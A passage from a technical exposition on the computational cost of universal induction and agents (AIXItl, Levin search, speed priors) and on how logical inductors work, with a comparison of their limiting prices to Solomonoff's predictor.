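The proof search takes even more computation, although it runs only once. Checking all strings of $l_P$ bits takes on the order of $l_P^2 \cdot 2^{l_P}$ steps, and a proof about a program is usually much longer than the program. With proofs of 1,000 bits, there are about $10^{301}$ strings to check. Hutter concluded that a direct implementation is possible at best for toy environments. *Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) adds that matching AIXI would require $l$, and therefore the computation time, to go to infinity.

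The theorem doesn't prove that the agent is practical to run. The published construction of a logical inductor is likewise computable but far too slow to use.

### Attempts to reduce the cost

Hutter's 2002 paper removes the factor $2^l$ for ordinary computing problems, in which a formal specification fixes the correct output for every input. The algorithm spends 10% of its time enumerating proofs that some program solves the problem within some time bound. It spends another 10% calculating these bounds for the given input, and 80% running the program with the lowest bound found so far. If $t_p(x)$ is a provable bound on the time that a correct program $p$ needs for the input $x$, the total time is at most

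$$5 \cdot t_p(x) + d_p \cdot \bigl(\text{time to calculate } t_p(x)\bigr) + c_p.$$

The constants $d_p$ and $c_p$ don't depend on $x$, so for large inputs the algorithm takes at most about five times as long as the fastest program with such a proof. But Hutter admits that the constants are "tremendous", and $c_p$ contains a factor of two to the power of the proof's length. With a 1,000-bit proof, the guarantee is useless for any computation shorter than $10^{300}$ steps.

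In *The New AI*, Jürgen Schmidhuber describes such constant-factor results as academic exercises and proposes searches that learn from earlier ones. Adaptive Levin search gives a program more time on later problems if it has solved an earlier one. A version without the universal guarantee solved some tasks with hidden information that traditional reinforcement learning could not. Schmidhuber's Optimal Ordered Problem Solver stores its successful programs so that later candidates can call or edit them. It spends half its time extending the most recent solution and half searching exhaustively for new ones. If a solution takes 60 bits to write from scratch but only 15 bits when it can call stored code, the Levin factor falls from $2^{60}$ to $2^{15}$. The benefit depends on whether the tasks have something in common and come in a suitable order.

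In *Computable Variants of AIXI which are More Powerful than AIXItl*, Katayama (2018) removes the limits on program length and running time. UCAI's environment models are programs in a language where every program stops, so the agent needs no time limit. It computes the infinite sum over these programs one digit at a time, starting with the shortest, and stops when the remaining programs have too little weight to change which action is best. If two actions had exactly the same value, it would never stop. Katayama therefore reduces each program's weight by a tiny random amount, at most one part in $2^{64}$. Exact ties then have probability zero, so the agent is computable with probability 1.

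A language whose programs always stop can't express every computable environment. Katayama argues that the environments it leaves out don't matter, because a physical world need not complete an unlimited calculation between actions. Such a world can still contain a general-purpose computer that works through a long calculation over many cycles.

UCAI's computation time still grows exponentially with the length of the program it needs to find. Suppose that after a long history the best explanation is a 100-bit program. Any shorter program that fitted the history would outweigh it, so the agent has to rule out all the shorter programs first, and there can be nearly $2^{100}$ of them. UCAI also plans exhaustively, as AIXI does. Katayama says the time saved by skipping longer programs is "unpredictable", though the agent can give its best current answer at a deadline. *Approaches to Artificial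 General Intelligence* likewise concludes that computation time remains the problem.

### Speed priors

Someone has to choose the time limit $t$ in AIXI*tl*, and a program that needs one step more counts for nothing. A speed prior instead reduces a program's weight gradually as its running time grows. It is a predictor, like the universal semimeasure $M$. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, define

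$$S_{Kt}(x) = \sum_{p \text{ prints } x} \frac{2^{-\ell(p)}}{t(p,x)},$$

where $t(p,x)$ is the number of steps that $p$ takes to print $x$. Each doubling of the running time costs as much as one extra bit of program length.

Schmidhuber's original 2002 speed prior is based on the postulate that the strings no program can print within $t$ steps should have a total probability of at most about $1/t$. Filan and colleagues show that this prior, $S_{\text{Fast}}$, gives a program a weight of $2^{-2\ell(p)}/t(p,x)$, up to a constant factor, so the program's length counts double in the exponent. *The New AI* describes an agent, AI*S*, which is AIXI with this prior in place of $M$.

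The loss bound follows from the same argument as for $M$. Suppose a 100-bit program prints the first $n$ symbols of a sequence in $n^2$ steps. Its term in the sum is $2^{-100}/n^2$, so the total log loss of $S_{Kt}$ over these symbols is at most

$$100 + 2\log_2 n.$$

For a million symbols this is 140 bits, compared with 100 for $M$. The corresponding figure for $S_{\text{Fast}}$ is about 240.

For noisy data, Filan and colleagues assume the source is "estimable in polynomial time". This means that some program can calculate the probability of any string of length $n$, up to a constant factor, in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of $n$. The excess loss of $S_{Kt}$ is then at most $2D_n + 2\sqrt{L D_n}$, where $D_n$ grows like $\log n$ and $L$ is again the expected loss of a forecaster who knows the source. The bound for $M$ has the same form, with the constant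 $\ln 2 \cdot K(\mu)$ in place of $D_n$. The excess per step still tends to zero.

Their proof fails for $S_{\text{Fast}}$ because a program that prints noisy data must contain the noise, and doubling the program's length counts that noise twice. Filan and colleagues suspect, but do not prove, that no similar bound holds for $S_{\text{Fast}}$ on noisy data.

| | $S_{Kt}$ | $S_{\text{Fast}}$ |
|---|---|---|
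| Proven loss bound | sources estimable in polynomial time, including noisy ones | noiseless sequences computable in polynomial time |
| Time to compute, any string of $n$ bits | at most doubly exponential in $n$ | at most exponential in $n$ |
| Time for the next prediction on a noiseless polynomial-time sequence | at most exponential in a power of $n$ | polynomial in $n$ |

Predicting the next bit requires approximating the prior for both possible continuations, which means running programs until the combined contribution of the rest is negligible. Ignoring smaller factors, the upper bound for $S_{\text{Fast}}$ on a 20-bit string is about $2^{40}$ steps, or a trillion. For $S_{Kt}$ it is about $2^{2^{20}}$, a number with more than 300,000 digits. The bounds differ because many long, fast programs could together still add noticeably to $S_{Kt}$, while $S_{\text{Fast}}$ penalizes length twice,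 which makes their contribution negligible.

The bound behind the table's one polynomial computing time contains a factor of $2^{2\ell(p)}$, where $p$ is the program that prints the sequence. For a 100-bit program, this factor is about $10^{60}$. Like AIXI*tl*, the predictor has to search through the shorter programs before it can rely on the right one.

Filan and colleagues also prove that no program can approximate either prior closely in polynomial time on all strings. The proof is the earlier diagonal argument with a polynomial time limit. A predictor that learns every polynomial-time sequence must therefore take more than polynomial time itself. Vladimir Vovk avoided this in 1989 by fixing the polynomial in advance. His predictor runs in polynomial time but has no guarantee for sources that need more time than the fixed polynomial allows. Agents built on context trees go further and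 average over a much simpler class of models.

Another option is to accept a predictor that is close to the universal mixture only on average. Suppose that, on data drawn from the mixture, the predictor loses on average only $\eta$ bits more than the mixture does. *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (Suwandi, 2026) shows that the predictor's total squared error in some environments of complexity $K$ can be of order $\eta \cdot 2^K$, even if the agent acts just as it did when the data were collected. With $\eta = 0.001$ and $K = 20$, this is about 1,000. An environment with a weight of one in a million hardly affects the average, so the predictor can be very wrong about it. For each of these environments, some computable predictor has an error this large, so computability does not prevent the problem. The loss bounds for speed priors, by contrast, apply to each source separately.

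### Worlds that are simple but slow to simulate

Physicists prefer theories with short descriptions and don't usually reject one because it is slow to simulate. Few people consider quantum mechanics improbable, for example, even though the best general methods known for simulating it on an ordinary computer take exponentially longer as the number of particles grows. A speed prior might therefore favour a longer, false theory that is faster to compute.

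The penalty is smaller than it looks, because a program that runs for $t$ steps loses only $\log_2 t$ bits. A program that needs $10^{30}$ steps loses about 100 bits. If the only competing program outputs random guesses, and so loses one bit per symbol, the slow program overtakes it about 100 symbols later than it would under $M$. Tracking all $2^{300}$ numbers that describe 300 two-state quantum particles adds about 300 bits to the penalty, and this part doesn't grow with the amount of data.

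This reply doesn't cover every slow world. If a program needs $2^n$ steps to print $n$ symbols, its penalty is $n$ bits, the same as the loss from random guessing, so the program never catches up with guessing. Filan and colleagues note that good predictions require the penalty factor to grow more slowly than exponentially. The penalty would also be prohibitive for a universe of $10^{80}$ quantum particles that no program can simulate efficiently.

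Schmidhuber accepts this consequence. He assumes that an efficient program computes our universe. He therefore predicts that large quantum computers will not work well and that apparently random events, such as radioactive decay, come from a fast pseudorandom generator. A large quantum computer that worked well would be evidence against his prior as a description of physics. It would matter less to someone who uses the prior only to make computable forecasts, because a predictor with a time limit could not finish simulating such a world.

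## How a logical inductor works

A predictor with a time limit often has to forecast the result of a calculation that it cannot finish. Ordinary probability theory allows a perfect Bayesian to be unsure how a hidden coin landed, but not to be unsure of the result of a calculation. For example, if the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, then that fact is a theorem of arithmetic and follows from 1 + 1 = 2. The laws of probability require a statement to be at least as probable as anything that implies it, so anyone who is certain that 1 + 1 = 2 must also be certain about the digit, even if nobody has calculated it.

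In *Logical Induction* (2016), Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues call this kind of doubt logical uncertainty and trace the problem back at least to I. J. Good in 1950. Their solution starts from an argument by Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, who defended the laws of probability by showing that anyone who breaks them will accept a set of bets, called a Dutch book, that loses money whatever happens. The philosopher Ellery Eells pointed out in 1990 that this standard is implausibly strict, because a bookmaker can make a Dutch book by knowing just one logical fact that the other person doesn't. For example, someone who offers even odds on the digit of π loses to anyone who has calculated it.

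Garrabrant and colleagues still test a reasoner by betting against it, but they weaken the standard in two ways. The bookmaker must be a polynomial-time program, and the reasoner fails only if such a bookmaker can win an unlimited amount while risking a limited amount.

### A market in sentences

At each time step, called a day, a program gives every sentence of a formal language a price between 0 and 1. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 0.75 can be read as a probability of 75%. A market is the computable sequence of these daily price lists.

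A deductive process supplies the market with a growing list of proven sentences. In the standard example, the list on day $n$ contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the usual axioms for the whole numbers) with a proof of at most $n$ characters. Most interesting theorems appear very late, so the prices are useful only if they become accurate before then.

A plausible world on day $n$ is a way of labelling all sentences true or false that respects "and", "or" and "not" and makes every sentence on the list true. It need not respect any other part of mathematics. Until the list settles the digit of π, the digit is 7 in some plausible worlds and not in others, although only one of these cases is mathematically possible.

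A trader is a polynomial-time program that produces an order each day. The order lists some sentences and gives a formula for the number of shares to buy in each, with a negative number meaning a sale. The formula may use any price up to and including today's. For example, a trader might order $0.6 - p$ shares, where $p$ is today's price. The formulas combine prices and fixed numbers using addition, multiplication, maximums, and division by numbers that are at least 1. These operations are continuous, so a tiny change in a price changes the order only slightly.

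To judge a trader, we calculate its net worth on each day in every world that is plausible on that day. The trader exploits the market if these values have a lower bound but no upper bound. Suppose a market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 0.5 forever, a trader buys one share a day, and the proof arrives on day 20. Before then, the shares are still worthless in some plausible worlds, so the trader could lose up to $10. From day 20 on, each share is worth $1 in every plausible world, so the trader's net worth grows by 50 cents a day without limit.

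A trader can also exploit a market by trading in sentences that nobody will ever prove or refute. Suppose a proof shows that at least one of two sentences is true, but no proof settles which. Ten shares of one at 20 cents and ten of the other at 30 cents together cost $5 and are worth at least $10 in every plausible world. If the prices stay there, a trader can repeat the purchase forever.

A market meets the logical induction criterion if no polynomial-time trader exploits it. Such a market is called a logical inductor over the given deductive process. The main theorem of Garrabrant and colleagues is that every deductive process has a computable logical inductor. They also list 17 properties that earlier writers had wanted from reasoning under logical uncertainty. They designed the criterion to achieve only two of these, computability and resistance to betting strategies, and then proved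 that ten others follow.

### The algorithm

The proof of the theorem is an algorithm, LIA, which simulates the traders and chooses prices that stop any of them from winning without limit. LIA first requires a list of the traders. No program can list exactly the programs that always finish, so LIA uses a list that pairs every program with every polynomial time limit. If a program has not produced a valid order when its time runs out, its order for that day is zero. This list includes every polynomial-time trader.

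LIA cannot simply add up all the orders, because a bad trader's losses could offset a good trader's winnings. A subroutine called Budgeter prevents this. Given a trader and a budget of $b$ dollars, it finds the plausible world in which today's order would leave the trader worst off, and scales the order down if the total loss there would exceed $b$. If a trader with a budget of $1 is already down 96 cents and today's order could lose another 12, Budgeter multiplies the order by one third. It does not change the orders of a trader that never comes close to its limit.

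Nobody can tell in advance how much a good trader must risk before it starts to win. A trader that first has to put $37 at risk would be useless with a budget of $1. LIA therefore enters copies of each trader with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on, so that at least one has enough money.

TradingFirm combines the copies into a single trader. It multiplies the order of trader number $k$ with budget $b$ by $2^{-(k+b)}$ and adds the results. Trader $k$ joins on day $k$, so there are only finitely many traders to consider on any day. The sum over budgets is infinite, but once a budget is too large to matter the orders are identical, and the rest of the sum is a simple geometric series. Since a copy with budget $b$ can lose at most $b$, all the copies together can cost the firm at most

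$$\sum_{k \ge 1} \sum_{b \ge 1} b \cdot 2^{-(k+b)} = 2$$

dollars.

Finally, MarketMaker takes the firm's combined order for day $n$, which is still a formula in that day's prices, and searches for prices at which the order gains at most $2^{-n}$ dollars in any world. The firm therefore gains at most $1 in total over all days. LIA publishes these prices and repeats the process the next day.

This is enough to limit every trader. Suppose the copy of trader $k$ with budget $b$ has a net worth of $v$ in some plausible world. It contributes $2^{-(k+b)} v$ to the firm, the other copies subtract at most 2, and the total is at most 1. Therefore

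$$v \le 3 \cdot 2^{k+b}.$$

No trader can exploit the market, because if one could, its copy with a large enough budget would pass through Budgeter unchanged and eventually exceed this limit. But the limit may be very high, about $100 million for trader number 20 with a budget of $5.

### Why suitable prices always exist

The prices and the orders depend on each other. With only one sentence to trade, this circularity is easy to resolve because the firm's orders change continuously with the price. If the firm buys at a price of 0.2 and sells at 0.8, it does neither at some price in between. If it still buys at a price of 1, it cannot profit, because a share is never worth more than $1. It also cannot profit from selling at a price of 0.

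With many sentences, the order for one can depend on the prices of all the others, and adjusting prices one at a time may never finish. The proof therefore uses Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which states that a continuous rule that moves points within a solid cube leaves at least one point where it was. Each point of the cube is a complete list of prices for the sentences that matter today, with one dimension per sentence. The rule raises each price by the number of shares the firm would buy and lowers it by the number it would sell, but never beyond 0 or 1. If the rule leaves a list of prices unchanged, then for every sentence the firm either does not trade, buys at 1, or sells at 0, so it gains nothing in any world.

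The prices at the fixed point may be irrational, but because the orders are continuous, nearby rational prices work almost as well. MarketMaker therefore allows a gain of up to $2^{-n}$ instead of requiring zero.

### Two traders and one sentence

Suppose that only the first two traders on the list care about a certain sentence. Trader A is number 1 and buys $0.9 - p$ shares. Trader B is number 2 and buys $0.3 - p$. Over all budgets, A's copies have a total weight of 1/2 and B's have 1/4. As long as no budget is exhausted, the firm's order is

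$$\tfrac12(0.9 - p) + \tfrac14(0.3 - p) = 0.525 - 0.75p,$$

which is zero at a price of 0.7. The price is closer to A's 0.9 than to B's 0.3 because A has twice the weight.

| | Trader A | Trader B |
|---|---|---|
| Shares bought at 0.7 | 0.2 | −0.4 |
| Gain if a proof arrives | +0.06 | −0.12 |
| Gain if a refutation arrives | −0.14 | +0.28 |
| Weighted gain after a proof | +0.03 | −0.03 |
| Weighted gain after a refutation | −0.07 | +0.07 |

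The weighted gains cancel whether the sentence is true or false, so the firm makes no net gain. LIA can set this price without determining whether the sentence is true.

The inductor learns over many such trades. Suppose a series of similar sentences comes up, and each is proved before the next trade. B loses 12 cents each time. After eight losses, the copy of B with a $1 budget has 4 cents left, and Budgeter cuts its ninth order to about a third. That copy can then no longer trade, so B's total weight falls from 1/4 to 1/8 and the price rises to 0.78. When the $2 copy has lost its money too, the price rises to about 0.83. It approaches 0.9 as more of B's copies run out of money.

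In this example, the price does not rise above 0.9, even though every sentence in the series is true. The weights are fixed, so A's success does not increase its weight. A trader gains influence by placing larger orders, which Budgeter permits because it counts past winnings as money the trader can afford to lose. The full list includes a trader that buys such sentences in growing amounts whenever the price is below 0.99, and it eventually pushes the price up.

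### A sentence about its own price

Logicians can construct a sentence that is true if and only if its own price today is below 0.5. At a price of 0.4 the sentence is true and a buyer makes 60 cents, while at 0.6 it is false and a seller makes 60 cents. A trader that buys one share below 0.5 and sells one otherwise would make money at every price, so no market could satisfy the criterion.

The continuity rule excludes this trader. Its closest permitted order falls steadily from buying one share at 0.49 to selling one share at 0.51, and is zero at exactly 0.5. If a trader instead always sells at 0.5 because the sentence is false at that price, the extra sales lower the price slightly, the sentence becomes true, and the trader loses.

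Garrabrant and colleagues prove the corresponding theorem for a sequence of sentences, where sentence $n$ is true if and only if its price on day $n$ is below some fixed $p$. This price tends to $p$ as $n$ grows. With $p = 0.8$, the prices end up so close to 0.8 that no trader can exploit which side of it they are on. The reflective oracles described earlier avoid a similar paradox by answering at random when a probability is exactly at the threshold. A logical inductor is deterministic and relies instead on the traders' limited precision.

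### What the traders enforce

The proof of each property of logical inductors shows that some trader could exploit prices that lacked the property. For brevity, the traders described below switch abruptly between buying and selling. The full proofs use continuous versions of these traders.

The simplest theorem is that every price converges. Suppose the price of a sentence keeps falling below 0.4 and rising above 0.6 forever. A trader can buy one share each time the price falls below 0.4 and sell it when the price rises above 0.6. It gains at least 20 cents each time and never has more than 40 cents at risk.

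The limits also obey the laws of probability. If the price of a proven sentence stayed near 0.9, a trader could buy a share every day for a sure gain of about 10 cents, so the prices of theorems converge to 1 and those of refutable sentences to 0. A sentence that the axioms neither prove nor refute has a limiting price strictly between 0 and 1. To prove this, Garrabrant and colleagues use a trader with one dollar, which buys one share when the price is below 50 cents, another when it is below 25 cents, and so on. If the price went to 0, the trader would get infinitely many shares for its dollar, and its net worth would be unbounded in the plausible worlds where the sentence is true. A similar result shows that the limiting prices dominate the universal semimeasure $M$.

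**Provability induction** is the property that, if a polynomial-time program can write down a sequence of theorems, the price of the $n$th theorem on day $n$ tends to 1, however long the proofs are. For example, suppose a very slow program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on every input, but no proof covers all inputs at once. The sentence "on input $n$, the output is 0, 1 or 2" is easy to write, and running the program to the end proves it. For all large enough $n$, a logical inductor prices this sentence close to 1 by day $n$, even if the run takes until day $2^n$ or longer.

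The trader behind this theorem buys a share of today's sentence if the price is below 0.9, waits for the proof, makes at least 10 cents, and starts again. If it finds such a price infinitely often, it exploits the market. The definition of exploitation sets no deadline and no interest rate, so the theorem holds however long the trader waits, though the wait would matter a great deal in practice. If the $n$th proof arrives on day $2^n$, the trader buys on day 1 and collects on day 2, buys again and collects on day 4, and completes its next three trades on days 16, 65,536 and $2^{65536}$, for a total profit of at least 50 cents. Garrabrant and colleagues note that a cleverer trader could profit sooner, though the theorem can be proved without one.

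Checking the $n$th sentence on day $n$ is an arbitrary choice. If a program can write down the sequence in polynomial time, it can also write down every second sentence, or only those numbered 1, 4, 9 and so on. The theorem applies to these subsequences too, so the price of sentence $n^2$ on day $n$ tends to 1.

The same theorem gives a logical inductor a limited kind of trust in its own axioms. For any computable function $f$, however fast it grows, there is a sequence of claims that Peano arithmetic has no proof of a contradiction with up to $f(n)$ symbols. If the axioms are consistent, each claim can be proved by checking all the proofs up to that length, and its price on day $n$ tends to 1. But the axioms do not settle the general claim that no contradiction exists, so its price converges to a limit below 1. Logical inductors lack the listed property of inferring a general rule from all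 its instances, because no computable method whose probabilities become coherent in the limit can do so for every universal claim.

**Learning pseudorandom frequencies** covers sentences with no usable pattern. A sequence of sentences is pseudorandom with frequency 10% if one tenth of them are true and the same holds for every infinite selection that a trader could make from the prices so far. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of sentences claiming that certain digits of π are 7s. The Ackermann function sets the positions of these digits, and it grows so fast that the $n$th one is far too distant to compute on day $n$. If these digits are pseudorandom, which nobody has proved, the price of the $n$th sentence on day $n$ tends to 0.1. The paper often uses the simpler claim "the $n$th digit of π is a 7", but polynomial-time programs can calculate that digit, so traders would soon drive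 these prices to 0 or 1.

Suppose instead that the price kept returning to 0.05. A trader could buy a small amount each time and limit its open purchases until earlier digits become known. One in ten of its shares would pay $1, so a thousand shares would cost about $50 and bring in about $100. If the price were too high, a trader could sell in the same way.

This does not guarantee that prices will match the observed frequency of true sentences. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a sequence that comes in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 sentences and so on. The sentences in each block are all true if a distant digit of π assigned to that block is even, and all false otherwise. A price of 0.5 is right throughout, but a block of a billion true sentences can bring the share of true sentences so far to about 90% or more. Using a weaker notion of pseudorandomness, which compares only sentences far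 enough apart for the earlier ones to be settled, they prove that the price still tends to 0.5.

The **self-trust** theorem states, roughly, that if a logical inductor conditions on the claim that it will price a sentence above 0.95 on some later day, it gives that sentence a probability of at least 0.95, even if today's price is low. The claim is itself a sentence about a computation, so it has a price like any other.

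One contract pays $1 if the sentence's later price is above 0.95 and the sentence is true. A second pays 95 cents if the later price is above 0.95, whether or not the sentence is true. If the first contract were cheaper today, a trader could buy it, sell the second, and profit whatever the later price turned out to be. If the later price is 0.95 or less, both contracts are worthless and the trader keeps the difference. If it is higher, the trader sells a share of the sentence for more than 95 cents, uses the first contract to cover that sale, and pays the 95 cents owed on the second from the proceeds.

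In the precise theorem, the condition takes effect gradually as the later price passes the threshold. A sharp condition would give the wrong result for a sentence that is true if and only if its own later price is below 0.5. Given that the later price is at least 0.5, this sentence is false, so its conditional probability today should be 0.

### The cost

MarketMaker finds its prices by trying one list of fractions after another until one is good enough. With 30 sentences and prices in steps of one cent, there are about $10^{60}$ lists. For each order, the algorithm must also consider the worlds in which the trader might lose money, and 30 sentences can be true or false in about a billion combinations. The permitted gain halves every day, so the search needs finer and finer steps.

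Garrabrant and colleagues leave LIA's running time largely unspecified, because it depends on the order of the traders and the speed of the deductive process. They describe the result as "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". Admitting only traders that run in, say, $n^2$ steps could save time, but the resulting market would miss patterns that take longer to find.

A trader's position in the list determines when it joins and how much weight its orders get. If the list is sorted by program length, a trader with a 100-bit program may be at position $10^{30}$. It then joins on day $10^{30}$, and its orders get a weight of $2^{-10^{30}}$, whereas Solomonoff's predictor would give a 100-bit program a weight of $2^{-100}$. An engineer could put promising traders first, but would have to know which ones they are.

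No logical inductor can run in polynomial time. If one did, a trader could calculate today's exact price for a sentence about its own price, then place a fixed order to buy or sell before the inductor announced that price. The order would satisfy the continuity rule because it would not vary with the price, and the trader would gain at least 50 cents on every such sentence. It could limit its risk by waiting for each result before trading again. A logical inductor must therefore do more computing than the traders it has to withstand, just as a predictor that learns every polynomial-time sequence needs more than polynomial time.

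More computing power would not remove the uncertainty about when the prices are good, because no computable function bounds the rate at which they converge. Take any program and consider the sentences "this program is still running after $n$ steps". If the program never stops, all of them are theorems, and the price of the $n$th on day $n$ tends to 1. If it stops, all but finitely many are refutable, and the price tends to 0. If we could calculate a day after which these prices stay within 0.1 of their limit, we could use the price on that day to determine whether the program ever stops, and no algorithm can do this for every program. We therefore cannot always tell whether a price of 0.95 today reflects a pattern that the traders have found or will soon fall.

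The criterion permits any prices for a finite time. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if two markets differ on only finitely many days, either both are logical inductors or neither is. For example, LIA would still be a logical inductor if every price on the first $10^{100}$ days were changed to 0. In outline, a trader can win only a finite amount on finitely many days, and if its later trades depend on the altered prices, another trader can make the same trades by storing those prices in a table.

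LIA satisfies a stronger condition than the criterion, since its limit of $3 \cdot 2^{k+b}$ dollars on each trader's net worth holds on every day. A market with $10^{100}$ ruined days can satisfy the criterion even if a trader exceeds that limit. But for all but the first few dozen traders, the limit is too large to constrain actual prices much. AIXI*tl*'s guarantee, by contrast, applies in full from the first cycle.

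It is also hard to see why LIA changes a particular price. In *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), Garrabrant and colleagues concede that the way it updates its beliefs "is not very transparent". LIA sets prices by balancing all the traders' orders, and nothing in the algorithm corresponds to a step of mathematical reasoning.

### A two-day run

Monastic Academy's *Logical induction in Python* is a small package that implements the algorithm and favors simplicity over efficiency. The user supplies one trader for each update, so the package does not enumerate all polynomial-time traders. Its documented example runs for two days. After the first day, "the sky is blue" has a price of 1 and "the sky is blue or the sky is green" has a price of 0, although the first sentence implies the second. After the second day, the prices are 0 and 1, respectively.

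The theorems about logical inductors allow any prices on the first two days, so these prices are consistent with all of them. The example shows that one can write the algorithm as a working program. But a test of provability induction would need a run long enough for the traders to find a pattern, and there is no way to calculate beforehand how long that is.

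## How a logical inductor compares with Solomonoff's predictor

Garrabrant and colleagues did not design logical inductors for practical use. They say logical inductors should be compared with Solomonoff's theory rather than with an efficient method such as belief propagation, which calculates approximate probabilities in networks of related variables. Solomonoff's predictor gives a probability to every string of observations, and a logical inductor gives one to every sentence of a formal language. With a small addition to the language, a logical inductor can also predict strings of bits, so we can compare the two directly.

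### Turning sentences into bits

The addition is infinitely many new symbols $b_1, b_2, b_3, \dots$ that the axioms do not mention. Each is a bare statement, true or false, which we read as "bit number $i$ is 1". The string 01101 then corresponds to the sentence "not $b_1$, and $b_2$, and $b_3$, and not $b_4$, and $b_5$". Write $P_\infty(x)$ for the limiting price of the sentence that the bits begin with $x$. Limiting prices obey the laws of probability, so $P_\infty(x0)$ and $P_\infty(x1)$ add up to $P_\infty(x)$, whereas $M(x0) + M(x1)$ can be less than $M(x)$. The forecast that a 1 follows $x$ is $P_\infty(x1)/P_\infty(x)$, just as Solomonoff's forecast is $M(x1)/M(x)$.

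No proof ever settles any of these sentences, because the axioms do not mention the symbols. Their prices depend entirely on traders that buy whatever looks too cheap. The simplest result about such prices is a pair of **Occam bounds**. Let $\kappa(\phi)$ be the length in bits of the shortest description of the sentence $\phi$, a close relative of Kolmogorov complexity. There is a positive constant $C$ such that every sentence the axioms do not refute has a limiting price of at least

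$$C \cdot 2^{-\kappa(\phi)},$$

and every sentence they do not prove has a limiting price of at most $1 - C \cdot 2^{-\kappa(\phi)}$.

The proof uses a family of traders. Trader $k$ has one dollar and buys up to $k+1$ shares of any sentence priced below $2^{-\kappa(\phi)}/(k+1)$. It therefore spends at most $2^{-\kappa(\phi)}$ on each sentence, and these amounts sum to at most one dollar. The trader cannot compute $\kappa$, but it can use estimates of $2^{-\kappa(\phi)}$ that approach the true value from below. If the bound failed for every $C$, then for each $k$ some sentence that the axioms do not refute would be priced so low that trader $k$ bought all $k+1$ shares. In worlds where that sentence is true, the trader would gain at least $k$ dollars.

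No member of this family exploits the market by itself, because its gain may be finite. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore combine them, taking trader number $j \cdot 2^j$ at a scale of $2^{-j}$ for every $j$. The combination risks at most $1/2 + 1/4 + \dots = 1$ dollar. Its $j$th member can gain at least $j$ dollars after scaling, so the combination can gain at least $j - 1$ dollars for every $j$, and its possible gain has no limit. No trader can do this against a logical inductor, so the bound must hold for some $C$.

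The Occam bound is too weak for predicting strings. A description of a string of zeros must include the string's length, which takes about 20 bits for a typical length of around a million. The bound therefore tends to zero as the string grows, and a predictor needs a bound that does not.

### The limit dominates M

Dominance supplies such a bound. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that for every logical inductor there is a positive constant $C$ such that, for every finite string $x$,

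$$P_\infty(x) \ge C \cdot M(x).$$

Trader $k$ again has one dollar. Its estimates of $M$ never exceed the true values, and it buys shares in a string when the price is below $1/(2(k+1))$ of the estimate. For $k = 9$ this fraction is one twentieth. Suppose the estimate for some string is 0.4 and the price is 1 cent. Then 25 shares cost 25 cents and would pay at least $25 \times 0.4 = 10$ dollars on average under $M$'s probabilities.

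If the limit did not dominate $M$, trader 9 would keep finding such bargains until its average payout under $M$ reached $10. Since $M$'s total weight is at most 1, the shares must pay at least $10 on some sequence of bits. No axiom excludes that sequence, so in some plausible world trader 9 gains at least $9 while risking only $1. The same happens for every $k$, so combining the traders as before gives a trader that exploits the market.

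The proof does not use any observed bits. The trader's profits are unrealized and exist only in worlds that no proof will ever rule out, but the definition of exploitation counts them.

Dominance gives the same kind of prediction bound that $M$ has. *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors* (2011) notes that dominance is all one needs to prove that universal induction converges. For log loss, the conditional probabilities multiply as before, so over $n$ bits

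$$\sum_{t=1}^{n} -\log_2 P_\infty(x_t \mid x_1 \dots x_{t-1}) \;\le\; -\log_2 M(x_1 \dots x_n) + \log_2 \frac{1}{C}.$$

Suppose that $C$ is $2^{-10}$ and that a 50-bit program prints the sequence, so that $M$ gives every prefix of the sequence a probability of at least $2^{-50}$. The limit's total log loss is then at most 60 bits, however long the sequence is, so the limit can give the correct bit a probability of one half or less at most 60 times.

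The real constant may be much larger, since the proof only shows that some $C$ exists. For the algorithm LIA, $C$ presumably depends on how early the relevant traders appear in the list. If they appear only at position $10^{30}$, the bound could allow something like $10^{30}$ bits of extra loss and would then be useless for any data we could collect.

The bound also applies only to the limit of the prices. The daily prices can be useless for an arbitrarily long, though finite, time. No program can calculate how long they will take to become accurate, and the same is true of $M$'s forecasts.

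### M does not dominate the limit

Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that $M$ does not dominate $P_\infty$. For every constant $C$, some string $x$ satisfies $P_\infty(x) > C \cdot M(x)$.

A completion of Peano arithmetic is a consistent assignment of true or false to every arithmetical sentence, with all the axioms assigned true. If we number the sentences, a completion becomes an infinite sequence of bits. The logical inductor's limit gives the set of all completions a positive probability, while $M$ gives it zero.

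The positive probability follows from uniform non-dogmatism. If a program can list a sequence of sentences that are all consistent with the axioms and with each other, then their limiting prices are all at least some positive $\varepsilon$. To prove this, Garrabrant and colleagues use, for each $k$, a trader that buys up to $k+1$ shares in total, each below $1/(k+1)$ dollars. All the sentences are true together in some world, so the trader gains at least $k$ dollars in that world. The, property applies to completions because a program can list ever longer statements of the form "the bits so far respect all the logical relations found so far".

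Garrabrant and colleagues use a simpler set of sequences in their proof, for which it is easier to show that $M$ gives probability zero. If all programs are numbered, a sequence belongs to the set when bit $i$ is 1 whenever program $i$ halts and outputs 1, and 0 whenever program $i$ halts and outputs 0. The bits for all other programs can be 0 or 1. $P_\infty$ gives this set a positive probability by the same argument as for completions.

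Suppose $M$ gave the set a probability of 0.1. Then some finite list of opening strings, with a total weight of at most 0.12, would cover almost all the sequences in the set. To find a suitable bit for program $i$, we could run the approximation to $M$ until it had found a weight of 0.08 on continuations of these strings long enough to include bit $i$, and then choose the value of that bit with the majority of the weight found. If this value were wrong, a weight of at least 0.04 would lie on sequences outside the set. That would leave at most 0.08 for the set, which is less than the 0.1 we assumed.

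We would therefore have a program that always stops and gives a suitable bit for every $i$. But no such program exists. We could write another program that asks it for the bit assigned to its own number and outputs the opposite, and the answer would be wrong. (The published proof treats the margins more carefully, but the idea is the same.)

This argument depends on approximating $M$ from below, so that weight we have found can never disappear. It fails for $P_\infty$ because prices can fall again. Garrabrant and colleagues conclude from this that $M$ may not give reliable beliefs about mathematics if we write sentences as bits and condition on one more axiom of Peano arithmetic each day. The probability of all the axioms so far tends to zero, so the conditional probabilities may be poorly behaved.

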